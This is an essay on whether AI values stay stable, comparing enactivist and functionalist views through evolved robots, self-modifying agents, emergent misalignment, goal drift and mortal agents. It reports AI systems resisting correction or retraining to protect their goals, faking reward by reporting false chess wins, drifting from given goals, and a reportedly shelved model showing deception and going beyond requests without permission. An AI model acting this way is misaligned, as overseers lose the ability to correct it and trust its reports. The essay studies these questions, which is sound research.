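Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, η is a constant that evolution sets for each connection, and p is zero whenever zⱼ is within its range. Suppose η is 0.1 and zᵢ is 0.8. If zⱼ is within its range, the connection doesn't change. If zⱼ is outside its range, at a level where p is 0.5, the connection changes by 0.04 at that step and keeps changing until zⱼ is back in range.

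Di Paolo evolved robots both to approach a series of lights and to keep their neurons within range. He then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during evolution. At first the robots could not find the lights, because a light on the left now looked like a light on the right. In most cases the swap also drove the neurons out of range, and their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

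The recovery depends on a link that evolution created between the two tasks. The neurons stop changing whenever their activity is within range, whether or not the robot is approaching a light. But in these robots the activity tended to be within range during an approach, so the connections that brought the neurons back into range also tended to restore the approach. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007), in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, say that this happens "very likely, though not necessarily". A robot could in principle find an arrangement that kept its neurons in range while it ignored the lights. It would then settle into a different disposition, and nothing would push it back to the old one.

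### What the second robot had at stake

Di Paolo and colleagues treat the recovery as a first step towards a model of sense-making. They describe the neurons' tendency to stay within range as "a minimal case of a self-sustained identity" and say that light has positive value for the robot. The enactive definition of value requires a precarious process, which is hard to find here.

A neuron that leaves its range can stay active indefinitely, without weakening, while its connections change. The robot's body never wears out, and the simulation supplies whatever energy it uses. Di Paolo and Iizuka admit that in a later robot of the same type, the body, sensors, motors and pattern of connections are "rather stable and not precarious". If that robot generates an identity of its own anywhere, they think it must be in the combined flow of neural activity and movement.

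One could reply that the robot has its current wiring to lose, but the wiring changes only because the designer wrote a rule that changes it. This is closer to a video game character losing health points than to a cell falling apart. The reply could rest on Iizuka and Di Paolo, who borrow from Spinoza the idea that each thing strives to persevere in its being. They define satisfaction as a state in which the system's organisation stays the same, and tension as one in which it changes. On this reading, a robot that has lost the light is in tension because its wiring is changing.

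The designers also supplied the range, the rule for changing connections and the reward for approaching light. Di Paolo and Iizuka call the ranges in their later robot rather arbitrary and note that light is relevant to the robot only because selection made it so. In an animal, need and behaviour are more tightly connected, because eating the food it finds relieves its hunger.

Neither robot is vulnerable, so the important difference between them is what happens inside each when it fails to reach the light. In the first, the signal could stay high as the robot moved away. In the second, failure usually disturbed the neurons, and this disturbance changed the connections until the robot succeeded again. Both robots have a fixed internal standard, since the range is as fixed as the signal's rule. But the second robot's standard applies throughout the network, and evolution had tied it to success.

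This gives limited support to the enactivist view that a value is more stable when the whole system regulates itself than when one part stores a target. The support is limited because the robots faced different challenges. Rohde and Di Paolo rewarded changes that raised a signal, whereas Di Paolo disturbed a robot's body and let it readjust. A robot that recovers from swapped sensors might still drift if someone selected its descendants only for keeping their neurons in range, not for finding lights.

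### Preferences that last for a while

Regulation of the whole can also produce preferences that come and go. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a robot they designed to study preferences, which they expected to be durable but not permanent. The robot can approach two kinds of light, A and B, and its neurons have a separate range for each.

The robot was shown both lights 100 times in a row, in random positions each time. It approached light B for about the first 25 presentations and light A for about the next 35, then changed again. In the middle of one of these periods, it would ignore the other light directly in front of it and look for the favored one outside its field of view. Around the time of a switch, its choice depended much more on the lights' positions.

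They also swapped the lights while the robot was on its way to A. If the robot was still far away, it changed course and followed A to its new position, but if it was already close, it continued to the same spot, where B now was. So even during a single approach, a nearby light could override the robot's preference for A.

Di Paolo and Iizuka think such changes are part of what makes behaviour autonomous. They consider it almost pathological that most evolved robots hang around their targets like moths around a flame. A more autonomous agent would finish one activity, be open to distractions for a time and then take up something new. This seems a reasonable way to move between activities, but it wouldn't ensure that the agent kept the same values. Someone who wants an agent to stay honest for forty years would want its commitment to honesty to be as persistent as the robots' attachment to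 their targets.

### The same need, different objects

A living body can change what is good or bad for it in the course of maintaining itself, as when a patient's metabolism comes to depend on a drug. His body maintains itself by adjusting to the growing doses, and this changes the drug from bad to good for him. If his body had been unable to adjust, the drug would have remained bad for him and killed him.

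Di Paolo and colleagues call this kind of change semantic drift too, because local mechanisms in the body no longer mean what they did when evolution selected them. Suppose the drug has always made the patient feel sick. When it was a poison to him, the nausea helped him avoid it, but now he needs the drug. To stay alive, he has to stop trusting a reaction that may have protected his ancestors for millions of years.

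An example separates the two things that could remain stable. Two cells live in a patch of sugar that more than replaces the 1 unit of energy each loses per minute. When each has 10 units, a mutation leaves both unable to use sugar but able to use another chemical nearby. The first cell steers by a sugar sensor, so it stays in the patch and runs out of energy after 10 minutes. The second steers by its energy store and turns at random whenever the store is falling. It leaves the sugar, wanders for six minutes and reaches the other chemical with 4 units left. Its store begins to rise there, so it stays.

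The first cell pursued the same thing until it died, while the second survived because it gave up sugar. Some bacteria do steer partly by their own metabolism, which helps them cope with changes in what they need. It also makes what they pursue less stable, because they will drop anything that stops sustaining them.

Self-maintenance can therefore secure one kind of stability. As long as an organism is alive, some things will be good for it and others bad, so *something* will continue to matter to it in the enactive sense. Whether the *same* things continue to matter depends on whether they still help it maintain itself. Oxygen probably will for as long as a person lives, but a particular food, friend or principle may not.

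An enactivist can answer that people also maintain habits and identities, and that a woman who has built her life around honesty will resist changes that threaten it. That may be true, but bodily needs can work against her honesty. A clerk who has refused bribes for years may take one when his daughter needs an operation he can't afford. A blackmailer would have no way to threaten someone who couldn't be hurt and who loved nobody who could be.

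Need can support honesty too. A shopkeeper who depends on her neighbours' custom has a standing reason to give them the right change, since they will go elsewhere if they catch her cheating. But if she learns to cheat without being noticed, she loses that reason, and her need for money gives her a reason to cheat. She will then stay honest only if she cares about honesty for some other reason.

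## Would trained dispositions stay the same as AI systems grow more capable?

A shopkeeper who learns how to cheat unnoticed has become more capable, and she may stop being honest as a result. Developers change AI systems in a similar way when they train them further, give them tools or set them longer tasks. Functionalists can argue that a capable enough agent will keep its values through such changes because it will act to protect them.

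### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, which represent their preferences as numbers, from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in 2012 and called the tendency "goal-content integrity". Neither was defending a theory of what values are, but functionalists can use the argument because it depends only on the role a goal plays in choosing actions:

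1. An agent with a goal chooses whatever it expects will best achieve that goal.
2. If its goal changed, it would later pursue something else, and would usually do less for the original goal.
3. A capable agent can foresee this and do something about it.
4. Such an agent will therefore try to keep its goal, unless something else it cares about weighs against doing so.

Suppose someone offers the invulnerable woman from the burning house a pill that would make her indifferent to children. The pill wouldn't hurt her, and she would feel content afterwards. But she refuses it because she would then walk past the next burning house. The argument requires only that her character could change, not that her body could break down.

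Enactivists derive values from self-maintenance. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) instead starts from a system's goal, arguing that the system has a reason to stay in operation if doing so helps it achieve that goal, not because life is desirable in itself. By the same reasoning, a system would have no reason to stay in operation if its goal would be achieved just as well without it.

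### A chess program that can rewrite its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when the argument holds. In one example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

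Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI wins half its games when it tries to win and one in twenty when it no longer cares. A win is worth 1 point, and each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. An endless series of games in which the AI wins half is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 5 points. An endless series of perfect scores is worth 10.

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Keeping the goal | Changing the goal | Result |
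|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | It changes the goal. |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, overlooking how the change would affect its play | 5 | 5 | It may do either. |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how the change would affect its play | 5 | 0.5 | It keeps the goal. |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent, meaning one that judges future outcomes by its current utility function, makes only harmless changes to itself. Intelligence alone doesn't ensure this. A hedonistic agent judges future outcomes by whatever utility function it will have at the time, so greater intelligence would make it better at finding a way to switch to one that is easier to satisfy.

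A realistic agent could still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. It would have kept its goal of receiving the reward, much as the rule behind the light-seeking robot's signal stayed the same after the signal stopped tracking closeness to the light. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent would resist correction if its designers had given it the wrong goal.

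Their proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that if an agent falls slightly short of this, its alignment may deteriorate exponentially over time. Discounting is one way this could happen. Suppose the chess program ignores any loss that looks smaller than 0.01 points. A loss of two-thirds of a win looks that small from forty games away, because 0.9 multiplied by itself forty times is about 0.015. The program could therefore accept a change that will do serious damage later. The paper finds that this deterioration doesn't affect agents that choose perfectly but have slightly mistaken beliefs.

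### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The goal-protection argument relies only on means-rationality, because it is meant to apply to capable agents whatever their goals. But they argue that an agent can drop a goal without failing to take suitable means to any goal it has.

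*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* includes an example about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. In a critic's simplified version, from a LessWrong discussion of the paper, the job takes two days, and Marian will lose her goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. She worked towards her goal while she had it and stopped only after she had lost it, so there seems to be no day on which she neglected a goal she had.

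The critic replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses it, just as she won't get one unless she buys the paint.

Southan and his co-authors accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself of the means she needed, for example by throwing away her brushes. They make an exception when the means she gives up is the goal itself, because when the wall is left unfinished, she has no goal that this fails to meet. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in failing to take the necessary means, and that Marian fails to take them while she still has the goal.

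The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a "wide-scope" view that seems to help Southan's side. On this view, someone who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. A student who wants to be a doctor but won't study could become coherent by giving up medicine. But when Marian walks past the button, she still has her goal, knows what it requires and doesn't do it, which is incoherent even on the wide-scope view. The critic seems to be right about her, as long as she wants a blue wall and not merely to do whatever she happens to want each day.

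Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI might protect its goals for reasons other than means-rationality. He disputes a claim about what rationality requires and doesn't predict what any AI will do. A program that picks whichever option scores best by its present goal will press the button, even if philosophers conclude that not pressing it would also have been rational.

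The objection does show that the protection has to come from how the agent evaluates the future, and a trained system might not evaluate it in the required way. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also reaches a weaker conclusion than Omohundro's. Using decision theory, he finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving even randomly chosen desires. A bias can be outweighed, particularly in an agent with several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an action that serves one of an agent's goals may not serve the whole set. For example, if a model is disposed both to be honest and to accept its developers' corrections, resisting retraining might protect its honesty but go against its willingness to accept correction.

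### What each view predicts

A strict enactivist should expect a language model not to defend its dispositions on its own account, since it has nothing at stake in keeping them. A functionalist should expect a system to defend its dispositions only if it has coherent goals, judges the future by its current goals, foresees a change to its dispositions and can act to resist it.

| Situation | Strict enactivist prediction | Functionalist prediction |
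|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the system | No defence on the system's own account | Defence only if the system meets all of these conditions |
| Training keeps optimising a fixed signal | The signal gradually stops standing for what it originally did | Drift, until the system has a goal of its own to protect, which may be the wrong one |
| The system becomes more capable | No more defence than before | More defence, if its goals also become more coherent |

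The last row is the clearest test. Greater capability doesn't make a system precarious, so the strict enactivist has no reason to expect it to bring better protection.

### Do larger models guard their preferences?

When Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the larger ones ranked outcomes more coherently. They also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. A model that did this exactly would give a 50% chance of $100 a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing.

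The researchers then wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two results. Larger models were more likely to rate a starting situation by its probable results. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. The larger models therefore seem to come closer to meeting two of the functionalist's conditions, coherent goals and foresight.

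Mazeika and colleagues also measured how models rated futures in which their own preferences had reversed. The severity of a reversal is the difference between the utilities the model originally gave the two outcomes. If a model gives a parrot a utility of 1 and a kayak 0, a future in which it prefers the kayak is a reversal of severity 1. Larger models tended more strongly to rate severe reversals lower than mild ones, a pattern that indicates more resistance to losing strong preferences than weak ones.

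The functionalist predicts this, but it is weak evidence that the models would protect anything. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. Larger models may also just be better at understanding a complicated description of their own future preferences. And in Zhou and Ackerman's essay competition, models wrote no better when winning would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. They might do equally little to prevent a change they had ranked low.

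This kind of coherence no longer requires a very large model. Zhou and Ackerman ranked each model's preferences, then used the ranking to predict those of that model's choices they had held back. The predictions were correct 93.6% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, which has only about 9 billion parameters, and 93.4% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is many times larger.

Values that are coherent at one time won't necessarily persist either. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to, and that hyperbolic discounting fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose a model values a sum of money at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × the wait in months). It will take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, which it values at $682. If both payments are delayed by five years, it values them at $143 and $183, so it plans to wait for the larger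 one. Five years later, it will take the $1,000 instead, although neither its weights nor its formula has changed.

### Reverting to pretraining

Larger models may express stronger attachment to their preferences when researchers ask about them, but they can also lose their safety training more quickly. Alignment training is a later stage of training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) examines what happens to the effects of this training when somebody trains the model again.

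Ji and colleagues measured how well a model fits a body of text by how far it can compress that text. A model that predicts a text well can compress it, because it has to record only what it failed to predict. They found that when further training disturbs a model, its fit to each dataset changes inversely with the dataset's size. The model keeps most of what it learned from the vast pretraining text and loses much more of what it learned from the far smaller alignment data. They call this tendency "elasticity".

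*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the experiments as showing that training an aligned model back towards its earlier state produced consistently lower error than training it forward. More deeply aligned models reverted faster, and larger models showed a steeper initial decline followed by a slower one. Ji and colleagues report that elasticity increased with model size and the amount of pretraining data, though they did not test it systematically throughout a model's training.

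Elasticity makes only the dispositions from pretraining robust, and it doesn't show that the model is defending them. A stretched spring returns to its old length without having a goal, and the model's behaviour may likewise depend only on the amount of data behind each disposition. Both a strict enactivist and a functionalist can accept the finding, but the functionalist can't cite it as an example of goal protection.

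Developers can replace a model's preferences even when those preferences are coherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested language models for six signs of rational choice, such as transitivity, and found broad support for treating them as agents with stable preferences. The researchers then fine-tuned an open model to have particular levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, and the new preferences carried over to situations outside the training data.

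The ease of this retraining counts less against the functionalist than it may seem, because in ordinary fine-tuning the model may not know that its weights are changing and has no way to stop it. The invulnerable woman couldn't protect her character either if someone put the pill in her coffee. In tests, some models have behaved in ways that would help their existing dispositions survive retraining, which is closer to what the functionalist expects.

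### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Retraining can also change dispositions that nobody meant to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

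The comparison suggests that the model learned more than how to write bad code. The code was the same in both cases, but the assistant was deceiving the user in only one. A causal-role functionalist might see this as evidence that a model's dispositions are connected, as a person's values are. If they are, a small amount of training can shift many of them at once. An enactivist could say that the model now imitates a different kind of person.

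*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar change in another model, Llama-3.3-70B, after training on risky financial advice. The researchers then tried to reverse the change by steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. They took a pattern associated with honesty from the original model and used it in two ways.

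| Measure | Original model | After financial training | With steering (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 40.7% | 24.2% and 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 and 60.6 |
| Score on an honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% and 74.6% |

Steering made the retrained model more honest than the original, though it only partly repaired the rest of its behaviour. The honesty pattern still promoted honesty after the financial training, whereas the light-seeking robot's signal came to stand for something else. The model's dispositions had changed, but at least one of the internal patterns behind them seems to have kept its meaning. Researchers looking for semantic drift therefore have to check what an internal signal does as well as whether behaviour has changed.

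Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to try to teach a model the narrow task without the broad damage. They found no strong case in which the model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. They could also use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. The effect of such training therefore depends partly on what was already in the model, which again fits connected dispositions better than separate rules.

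### Losing the thread in a long task

An agent's goal can drift even when its weights stay the same. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave language models a goal in a simulated stock-trading task and then exposed them to competing goals. In some runs, the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its main one. The researchers measured how much its behaviour then differed from that of an agent without such pressure.

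The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. But every agent drifted to some extent, and they drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt. Arike and colleagues found evidence that the agents became more prone to pattern-matching as their context grew longer. An agent that has long bought shares for profit may keep buying them because its context is full of such purchases, even after its instructions call for something else.

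These models date from 2024, and later ones may do better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which uses the original test code, still concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes the same weakness in conversation. According to the paper, a language model forms new objectives from the latest prompt and doesn't carry a commitment forward. For instance, if a user says that vaccines cause autism, a model that should give accurate information may reply that "there are debates" to stay agreeable.

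When an agent drifts, it loses a goal it was given in words, which is different from losing a trained disposition. The tendency to continue a pattern also comes from training, and it persists very well. But if an agent stops being honest whenever a conversation gets long enough, its honesty is inconsistent even though its weights haven't changed. A functionalist has to conclude that many agents don't yet meet the conditions for protecting their goals. A strict enactivist won't be surprised by drift, but people also lose sight of their goals in long tasks, so drift alone can't show that a system has no values.

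### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer that replaces its model with a newer one can't assume that good conduct will carry over. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as its most capable broadly deployed model. It planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it had permission to do and the other of how it reported its actions. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond a request without checking back for directions.

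The case clearly contradicts the idea that each new model will be at least as well aligned as the last. It is less useful as a test of goal protection, because a model can protect its dispositions from change only if it has some influence over the change, and nothing in these reports suggests that GPT-6 Astra had any influence over how its successor turned out. The results also come from particular tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

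OpenAI's decision provided a kind of stability from outside the models. If a company releases only models that pass its tests, the models people use may behave similarly for years, even if none of them does anything to protect its own dispositions. This resembles a population of light-seeking robots in which the ones that drift break down. How stable the models' behavior remains depends on the quality of the tests.

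### One system or its successor?

"The model kept its values" can mean that one system still has the dispositions it had before it learned more, or that a newly trained system has dispositions like those of the system it replaced. GPT-6.1 Astra's results don't show that GPT-6 Astra changed, because they come from a different system.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how a new model was trained. A developer may continue training an existing model, start again from the same pretrained model, or train a new one from random weights. Only continued training starts from the existing model's final weights.

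Successive models may have similar values even if no model passes its values to the next. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models grew, even across model families, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models agreed almost perfectly in the values they stated, far more than people did, but often behaved in ways that departed from those values. If models agree because they learned from similar data, their agreement is no evidence that any of them would keep its values under pressure.

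Most of the evidence about scale compares different models in this way, so it can't show how one system changes as it becomes more capable. A better method is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) does this with the model OLMo-3 during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers ask each checkpoint to do things such as organise a climate conference or manage a team of three. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for subgoals nobody asked for, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. Comparing the scores across checkpoints can show whether one system's tendencies grow as training continues, although the scores depend on what the judging model detects in the text.

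The goal-protection argument does apply to successors if the agent's goal concerns the world and not just its own conduct. If the invulnerable woman had to retire and could choose who answered calls for help after her, she would pick someone who cared about children. A model that had a similar goal and helped train its successor would have a reason to pass the goal on, but a model whose only goal was never to lie itself would not, since its successor's lies wouldn't be its own.

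### Results that fit both views

Suppose a future model learns that its developers intend to make it less honest, and argues against the plan. A functionalist could say it is protecting a value. An enactivist could reply that the protest has only the structure of purposeful action, modelled on the writing of people who defended their principles. If the model instead gave up its honesty without protest, the enactivist could take this as confirmation of their view, and the functionalist could say the model's goals had not been coherent enough.

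The dispute is testable only if each side says in advance what result would count against its view. A functionalist could specify how coherent a model's preferences must be, and how well it must foresee the effects of retraining, for the goal-protection argument to apply. If models that met this standard and could influence their retraining kept their dispositions no better than other models, the argument would be wrong about them. A strict enactivist could agree that the prediction of drift had failed if a model with no precariousness kept the same dispositions through years of new tasks and further training.

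The existing experiments can't show whether precariousness affects stability, because none of the language models in them is precarious, so there is no precarious system to compare them with. When a model's goal drifts after 100,000 tokens, the cause might be that it has nothing to lose, but it might equally be the way it handles long texts, which engineers could improve without making it any more vulnerable.

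## Building machines that have something to lose

Language models don't have to maintain themselves, and some researchers want to build machines that do. They expect a machine with needs to care about what it does, and several expect it to care about people too.

### Would similar beings share values?

Cannon proposes giving AI systems something to lose as a way to make their values match human ones. Developers usually try to specify the right goal, but they risk repeating the mistake of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because that included his food. A machine that could go hungry might have recognized the problem with his request.

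Cannon's argument has five steps:

1. What has value for a being depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on the kind of being it is.
3. So what has value for a being depends on the kind of being it is.
4. Similar kinds of being share values.
5. So if AI systems and people were similar kinds of being, they would share values.

As a rough guide for designers, Cannon lists four features of human beings: they have bodies, live in natural and social surroundings, extend their abilities with tools, and must keep themselves alive.

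Step 4 is the weak step because it doesn't follow from step 3. People are very similar to one another, yet they have built nuclear weapons that threaten them all. Cannon raises this case and accepts that similarity would not guarantee shared values. The hope is that similar beings would at least see the same things as problems, even if they disagreed about solutions.

But beings can also fight *because* they are similar. Two people lost in a desert with one bottle of water both care most about surviving, and only one can have the water. If one of them were a robot that ran on sunlight, it could hand over the bottle without endangering itself.

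It also matters how a machine resembles people. A crocodile has a body, lives in a particular environment and must eat to stay alive, but nobody would trust it with a child. Upbringing and affection are probably part of what makes people trustworthy, and it isn't obvious that a machine would need a precarious body to have something like them.

Cannon also notes that people want AI partly because it is tireless, and that the more closely a machine resembles a human being, the more of that advantage it loses. A robot night nurse that got as tired as a human one might understand exhausted patients better, but someone would have to replace it while it rested.

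### An identity that nobody designed

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, had already described what an enactivist would require of such a machine. Their aim was to understand living minds, not to make AI safe. They required adaptivity and constitutive autonomy. A system has constitutive autonomy when it produces and maintains its own identity.

They use an imaginary robot on a table to explain why adaptivity is not enough. The robot counts as viable as long as it keeps moving and doesn't fall off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on the left half of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as failure but would make no difference to the robot. For a limit to matter to a system, it has to come from the system's own organisation.

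Froese and Ziemke call constitutive autonomy the "hard problem" of enactive AI. An engineer has to create conditions in which an agent forms by itself, because she can't write an identity directly into the machine. Artificial evolution doesn't help, because it starts from individuals that somebody has already specified.

They expect such an agent to be unusually robust. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but can't protect its own switch, whereas a self-producing system also maintains the parts that do the regulating. This is one of the more direct arguments that self-maintenance brings stability, but self-maintenance stabilises the system's organisation, which an organism can preserve by changing what it pursues, like the cell that survived by giving up sugar.

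The requirement also makes it harder to build a machine that shares human values. Froese and Ziemke want the designer to have no direct influence on the agent that emerges, and a designer without that influence can't choose what the agent will value.

### Needs that a designer can write down

Later proposals mostly avoid the hard problem by letting the designer choose the needs. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose that an intelligent machine should have its own goal of self-preservation. It would pursue this goal through homeostasis, keeping its internal conditions within a range compatible with life. They suggest using soft robotics to build such machines, and they cite work on artificial skin that can locate damage. Signals about the state of the machine's body might then play the role that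 feelings play in an animal.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns the idea into a training method. Suppose a robot works best with 10 units of energy and has 6. Its "drive", the distance from its ideal energy level, is 4. A meal of 3 units reduces the drive to 1, which earns the robot a reward of 3. A second meal would take it to 12 units and raise the drive to 2, for a reward of −1. According to *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that learn this way minimise their future deviations from the ideal, giving less weight to distant ones. The same meal can be good or bad for the robot depending on its condition. This is closer to the enactive idea of value than a fixed reward for eating is, although the designer still chose the ideal level.

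Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to make a network's functioning depend on its choices. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits. Its learning rate, which sets how far each correction changes its weights, started at 0.005. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could accept or refuse a change of 0.0005 to this rate. The change was an increase if the current image showed a digit from 5 to 9 and a decrease if it showed a digit from 0 to 4. The network tested the change on a simulated copy of itself, using recent images, and accepted it if the copy classified them more accurately.

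The researchers then swapped labels during training, so that a picture of a zero might start to count as a nine. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating one kept improving.

In the published algorithm, however, the network risks less than the description suggests. If it misreads a 3 as an 8, it tests an increase in its learning rate, and if it accepts, it gets that increase. It misses the option of a decrease, but it never accepts one change and gets a harmful one instead. Man and colleagues also didn't compare the network with standard methods that adjust learning automatically, so the benefit may have come from having an adjustable learning rate, whether or not anything was at stake.

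The network did well because it quickly discarded old associations, which is nearly the opposite of keeping a value. The researchers themselves had written the only thing that persisted, a rule for judging every change by its effect on accuracy.

### From vulnerability to empathy

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, argue that a robot needs artificial vulnerability to have full empathy. They warn that robots which only recognise feelings, or act as if they shared them, will behave like sociopaths. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes how Damasio would put this into practice. The system would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them balanced. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. Damasio has received a US patent for the idea.

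Human sociopaths are as vulnerable as everyone else but lack empathy, so vulnerability can't be enough to produce it. A "health" variable that falls when the machine misbehaves is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary penalty. The machine might learn to keep the variable steady without behaving well, much as the light-seeking robot kept its signal high while avoiding the light.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to explain how care for others could arise. They propose mortal agents that maximise "empowerment", roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. An agent in a room with eight unlocked doors has more empowerment than one in a room with a single door, and a dead agent has none. Other agents can open doors or lock them, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a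 reason to keep its partners alive and able to act.

That is a reason to look after a useful ally, but a much weaker reason to look after a dying man who can do nothing in return, and eldercare is one of the jobs Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind. They also argue that an agent with imperfect control even over itself may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, but the dying man may not be a reliable partner.

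The best evidence they cite points to a different source of care. In one experiment, two agents each had to keep an internal state in balance to survive. An agent helped its partner only when the partner's need counted as part of its own drive; observing the need was not enough. The agents were vulnerable in both cases, so the difference came from the link between one agent's drive and the other's need. An engineer could try including the partner's need in an agent's drive and leaving out the agent's own, which would produce something like the invulnerable woman in the burning house.

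### A mortal agent that asks for protection

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, published the most detailed recent experiment in August 2026. They began with the three things that Birhane and McGann had said language requires, and turned each into a condition that an engineer can check:

- *Embodiment* requires a continuing body whose state limits what the agent can do and which bears the consequences.
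- *Linguistic participation* requires that each side's words or signs change how the other acts later.
- *Precariousness* requires that the agent regulate conditions of its own continuation, that these can fail, and that changes in them affect its later behaviour.

Six earlier systems already meet this standard. In one, four language-model agents lose power every turn and shut down permanently if it runs out.

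The agent that Chen and Chen built is much simpler than a language model. Its simulated body starts with 350 units of health and can never regain what it loses. In each encounter, a partner makes a polite or businesslike request. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange, refuse but still appeal, or refuse in silence. The agent then ages unless the partner protects it.

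At full health, ageing reduces an agent's health by about 4 units per encounter. Answering reduces it by 1.75 units, refusing with an appeal by 0.25, and silence by nothing. These losses grow as health falls and roughly double near death. A healthy agent is therefore better off answering than staying silent if answering gives it more than about a 44% chance of protection, because 1.75 is about 44% of 4. The agent estimates these chances from experience and favours the action it expects to leave it the longest remaining life.

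Each agent spent 60 encounters learning about its partners. In one group, partners tended to protect an agent that answered polite requests with an appeal and businesslike requests with an offer of exchange. In another group, the pattern was reversed. The agents learned whichever pattern they had met and applied it to new requests from strangers. This knowledge added about 1.5 encounters to a remaining life of about 27, compared with a policy that ignored the request's style and the partner's identity.

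Health affected the agents' choices only slightly. Chen and Chen compared the choices each agent made when its health was high with those it made when it was close to death. Hiding an agent's health from the part of the program that evaluates actions reduced the difference by about five percentage points.

To isolate the effect of precariousness, they continued the same 400 trained agents in three versions. In each, they compared the kind of answer that suited the partner with the kind that didn't.

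| Version | What happens to damage | Effect of the suitable answer on the chance of protection | Effect on health at the next encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortal | It accumulates until the agent dies. | About 30 percentage points higher | Better health |
| Reset | The program restores health after each encounter. | About 30 percentage points higher | None |
| Non-mortal | There is none, and the agent earns points instead. | About 30 percentage points higher | None |

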